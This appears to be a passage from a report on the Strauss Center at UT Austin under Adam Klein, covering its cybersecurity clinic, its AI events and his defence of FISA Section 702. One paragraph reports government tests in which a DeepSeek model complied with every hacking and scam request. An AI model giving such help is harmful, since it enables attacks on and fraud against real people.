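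Chesney is dean of one partner and a founder of the other, so he may well have helped bring them together. But Frazier and Rozenshtein did not mention him when they launched the podcast, and Seeligson credited Frazier with the AI Innovation and Law Program. Chesney's clearest contribution to AI at the law school is the teaching strategy he set out in the memo.

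## The center under Adam Klein since 2022

Klein had been Chesney's deputy for a year when the board chose him as director. The Strauss Center announced the choice on July 11, 2022. Chesney praised his "innovative approach to technology policy issues". Klein said he wanted to expand the center's work across campus and on questions facing national security leaders.

### A specialist in surveillance law

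Klein had spent much of his career in Washington. After law school at Columbia, he clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia and for Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, and practiced at a large law firm. He later studied government surveillance as a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a bipartisan think tank. In 2018 the Senate confirmed him as chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism programs, according to the Strauss Center's *Adam Klein Joins Strauss as Director of New Program on Technology, Security* (2021).

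In 2020 Klein obtained applications the government had filed under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law on electronic spying for intelligence purposes inside the United States. He published a white paper on 19 of them the next year, and Lawfare's *Adam Klein on FISA Applications* advertised a discussion of his findings. Special Counsel John Durham's 2023 report on the investigations surrounding the 2016 election cited Klein's recommendations for closer scrutiny of how the FBI uses the law (Strauss Center, *Director Klein Cited in Durham’s 2016 Election Report*, 2023).

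Chesney and Klein have both worked on counterterrorism and intelligence law. Chesney's cybersecurity work was mainly about who may break into computers and how to get people to secure their own. Klein is more interested in what information a government may collect about people and who makes sure it follows the rules.

The technology program's main research project, "Safe and Free", reflects that interest. The series of papers, which the center launched in 2023, compares surveillance laws and safeguards across democracies. Thorsten Wetzling's paper on Germany cited a report that the country's foreign intelligence service was copying 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at a hub in Frankfurt. Klein later used the example before the US Senate to argue that large-scale collection from the internet is normal for a major power.

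### The Texas Cybersecurity Clinic

The clinic is the center's main addition to cybersecurity teaching since Chesney's directorship. It is open to graduate students and upper-level undergraduates from almost any field, with no cybersecurity experience required. Applicants need a grade average of at least 3.25 and two free semesters, according to the Strauss Center's *Texas Cyber Clinic*. The application includes a question about what they would do if they found a weakness at a client and knew a fix that they had not learned in class and had never tried.

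In the first semester, students learn how to list an organization's equipment and data, assess the risks, control who has access and respond to an attack. The course also covers the security of cloud services and AI, according to a Strauss Center flyer. In the second semester, teams of three or four each take on one client. They assess its defenses and then design and deliver a plan to improve them, with advice from working professionals. The service is free and takes no more than two hours of the client's staff time a week. The center looks for Texas organizations that run critical infrastructure and have fewer than 250 employees and little or no cybersecurity support.

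Francesca Lockhart teaches both courses and leads the clinic. The clinic takes seven to ten clients a semester, which implies 21 to 40 students at a time and perhaps 14 to 20 clients a year. That is too few clients to make much difference to the security of Texas as a whole, so the clinic's value depends heavily on what its students do afterward.

The clinic's first class started in 2023. One member, Jose Torres, discovered an interest in cybersecurity there and helped a city government. In December 2025, students joined the university's security operations center in a mock audit of a school district, using the state's standards for managing risk (the Strauss Center's *Latest News*). One client has credited its team with helping to establish its security policies, and a student has said the clinic played a major role in their getting a job. The center chose these testimonials for its website,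 and they can't show how often clients carry out their plans or whether clients suffer fewer attacks.

On October 18, 2023, the Strauss Center (2023) announced a $500,000 grant from Google's philanthropic arm to expand the clinic, then called the Applied Cybersecurity Community Clinic. Google also offered volunteer mentors, physical security keys and scholarships for its cybersecurity certificate. The grant was larger than any of the Hewlett Foundation's awards to Integrated Cybersecurity Studies. It was part of a $20 million national program, and by June 2024 Google was funding 15 new clinics elsewhere, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics* (2024). Like Hewlett's grants to Texas, Google's came from a decision to fund the same kind of work in many places.

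The clinic opened under Klein, but Chesney probably contributed to its origins. The Strauss Center's *Office Hours* traces it to discussions among the center, the City of Austin and the advisory board of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Chesney and Austin's mayor were both on that board. Hewlett's 2022 award for free cybersecurity help, which fits the clinic's purpose, came only two months after Klein took over.

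The center has continued Chesney's older programs. It still sponsors the LLM concentration and the student fellowships, and it held another regional round of the Cyber 9/12 contest in Austin on January 31 and February 1, 2026, according to the Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity*.

### Artificial intelligence, in public and in private

The center's AI work under Klein has consisted mostly of teaching, events and articles by its fellows. In spring 2026 he taught "Artificial Intelligence and National Security: Law and Policy", a course listed on Texas Law's page *Adam I. Klein*. He also chairs the university's advisory committee on classified research, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's page *Adam I. Klein*.

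The fellows have usually published elsewhere. In late 2023 Chinmayi Sharma argued in Lawfare that AI engineering should become a profession with higher standards, and that the turmoil at OpenAI that November had discredited the idea of letting AI companies regulate themselves. In April 2026 Megan Ezekannagha published a two-part article on AI and the law of war with West Point's Lieber Institute. She argued that AI could help the Army speed up counterfire, in which an army locates and strikes the weapons firing at it.

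The *Texas National Security Review*, which the center runs with the Clements Center, has also covered military AI. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who directs the center's Asia Policy Program, interviewed the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz for the journal. She asked how much governments' promises to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions are worth when any use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify, according to the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

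Less is public about the workshop that the center and CNAS held in Washington on October 22, 2026, "Open Models for U.S. National Security Research". An open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to inspect and alter, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Researchers can adapt such a model to their needs, but so can criminals and hostile governments. The workshop was private and invitation-only. In a news item on November 2, the Strauss Center gave the workshop's subject and said that policymakers, researchers and AI experts took part.

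In August, CNAS (2026) had already promoted an article arguing that Chinese models have weak safeguards and are displacing American open-source developers. In US government tests, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article helps explain why CNAS, one of the workshop's hosts, cared about the subject, but it doesn't show what the workshop concluded. Klein used to work at CNAS, so the partnership may well have come through him.

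A roundtable on cybersecurity in Texas left more of a public record. The Strauss Center held it with the company ON2IT Cybersecurity and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and the guests included state legislators and leaders of Texas Cyber Command, a new state agency. They discussed how AI is changing the threats, how to extend shared security services to smaller public bodies, and how to coordinate during an attack. The Strauss Center (2026) reported in August that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law had written up the findings, and that write-up is the main document from the event.

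### Section 702

Klein has been most prominent as a defender of Section 702 of FISA. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with the compelled help of American companies and without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the program's rules once a year. The program also picks up messages between those foreigners and Americans. The FBI can search its share of the collection for information about a particular American, and civil-liberties groups want it to get a warrant first.

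Klein argued against a warrant rule before the Senate Judiciary Committee on January 28, 2026. In his written testimony, *Review and Reform* (Klein, 2026), he mainly argued that a search is most useful early in an investigation, when an agent doesn't yet know whether a suspect has foreign contacts and so usually lacks the evidence to get a warrant. In an interview that April, quoted in the Strauss Center's *FISA’s Surveillance Powers Conflict Continues in Congress* (2026), he gave the example of a tip that someone in the United States supports the Islamic State and is posting online about buying weapons. He said an agent could talk to people in the community and check FBI databases, but could not get a warrant at that stage.

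He also thought the harm to privacy was modest. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, and its searches for Americans fell from nearly 4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024. Congress had added dozens of safeguards in 2024, and he wanted to give them time to work. He supported one further change, to make it easier for members of Congress to follow the surveillance court's proceedings. Otherwise he wanted Section 702 made permanent, or at least extended for eight years.

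Klein has strong evidence that the program is useful. In 2023, 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it. His case against warrants is harder to check, because it relies partly on successes that the government selected from secret files. In one, the FBI ran a search on an American, found a link to a foreign terrorist group and stopped an attack within weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether a warrant would have come too late. The fall in searches weakens one practical objection to warrants, since judges could handle a few thousand requests far more easily than millions. It doesn't affect Klein's main objection, that agents would often lack the evidence to apply for a warrant.

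Critics dispute how well the safeguards work. EPIC (2026) reported that a coalition of privacy groups sent the committee a letter for the same hearing calling for reforms. In a Senate speech published on govinfo, a senator critical of the Trump administration said the FBI had run more than three times as many "sensitive" searches in 2025 as in 2024. The senator added that the surveillance court had found "deficiencies" in how the government searches for Americans, and that the administration was appealing the ruling instead of releasing it. Sensitive searches are only one category, so their number could triple while the total stayed low. But Klein's figures stop at 2024, so they don't cover the period that most worried the senator.

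Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, for NPR, that collection could continue until the court's yearly approval ran out, though some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge their orders in court. In a November Wall Street Journal op-ed, "A Vital National Security Tool Shouldn't Go Dark", Klein and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, urged Congress to renew the law before its session ended.

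In June, Cornyn had objected to Senator Ron Wyden's offer to extend the law for nine months with warrant requirements, and to a five-week extension with transparency reforms, according to Demand Progress' *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026). Demand Progress is an advocacy group that favors the warrant rule, but its account shows that the dispute was about the terms of renewal as well as the deadline.

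Baratta (2026) wrote in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that, after the midterm elections, supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defense bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Privacy advocates objected to the timing, telling Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that a vote before the new members arrived would go against the voters' wishes.

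Klein brought his expertise and views on Section 702 with him to the center, which gives him a platform and a title for this work. While at CNAS, Klein (2017) urged Congress in testimony to renew Section 702 with its powers intact. The ACLU had named him in disputing an earlier op-ed of his, arguing that searching for Americans without a warrant defeats the purpose of a law that forbids targeting them.

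In October 2026 the center announced that Senate Majority Leader John Thune had appointed Klein to the congressional FISA Reform Commission. Demand Progress accused Thune and other senators of preferring to let Section 702 lapse rather than accept warrants, so critics are unlikely to see Klein as a neutral choice.

### Borders, climate, space and the wider university

Technology and surveillance are only part of the center's work. It published nine news items between September 17 and October 12, 2026. Three were about the cybersecurity clinic, two about Asia and two about national security law. The other two announced a student award in space policy and a new program to help law students find work in the federal government and Washington. These counts reflect publicity more than effort, but the mix is similar in other years.

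The long-running Central America and Mexico Policy Initiative publishes regular reports on asylum seekers and conditions at the US-Mexico border, based partly on interviews with Mexican officials. In 2024 The Washington Post used data from the initiative's director, Stephanie Leutert, on migrants who drowned between 2017 and 2023 while trying to cross the border. The Asia Policy Program and the Intelligence Studies Project reported in October 2026 on police training facilities that China had built in at least four countries, including Nepal and Costa Rica.

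Joshua Busby, one of the center's Distinguished Scholars, won the 2026 Grawemeyer Award for a book on climate change and security that drew partly on research he began in the center's programs well before Klein became director. In energy, Alan Kuperman follows efforts to replace bomb-grade uranium in the reactors of Navy vessels.

The university is now expanding its national security teaching beyond what the center could manage alone. Irving (2026), in *New Faculty, New Degrees Elevate UT as a National Security Leader*, reported for the university that it had announced more than 20 new faculty members and national security leaders for fall 2026, across several schools and centers. The LBJ School began a master's degree in national security that fall, and an undergraduate major in strategy and statecraft will follow in 2027. Irving described the Clements Center as central to the effort and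 listed the Strauss Center among several other participants. Most of the 20 new people she named specialize in history, strategy, intelligence or international relations, and only two have technology listed among their subjects.
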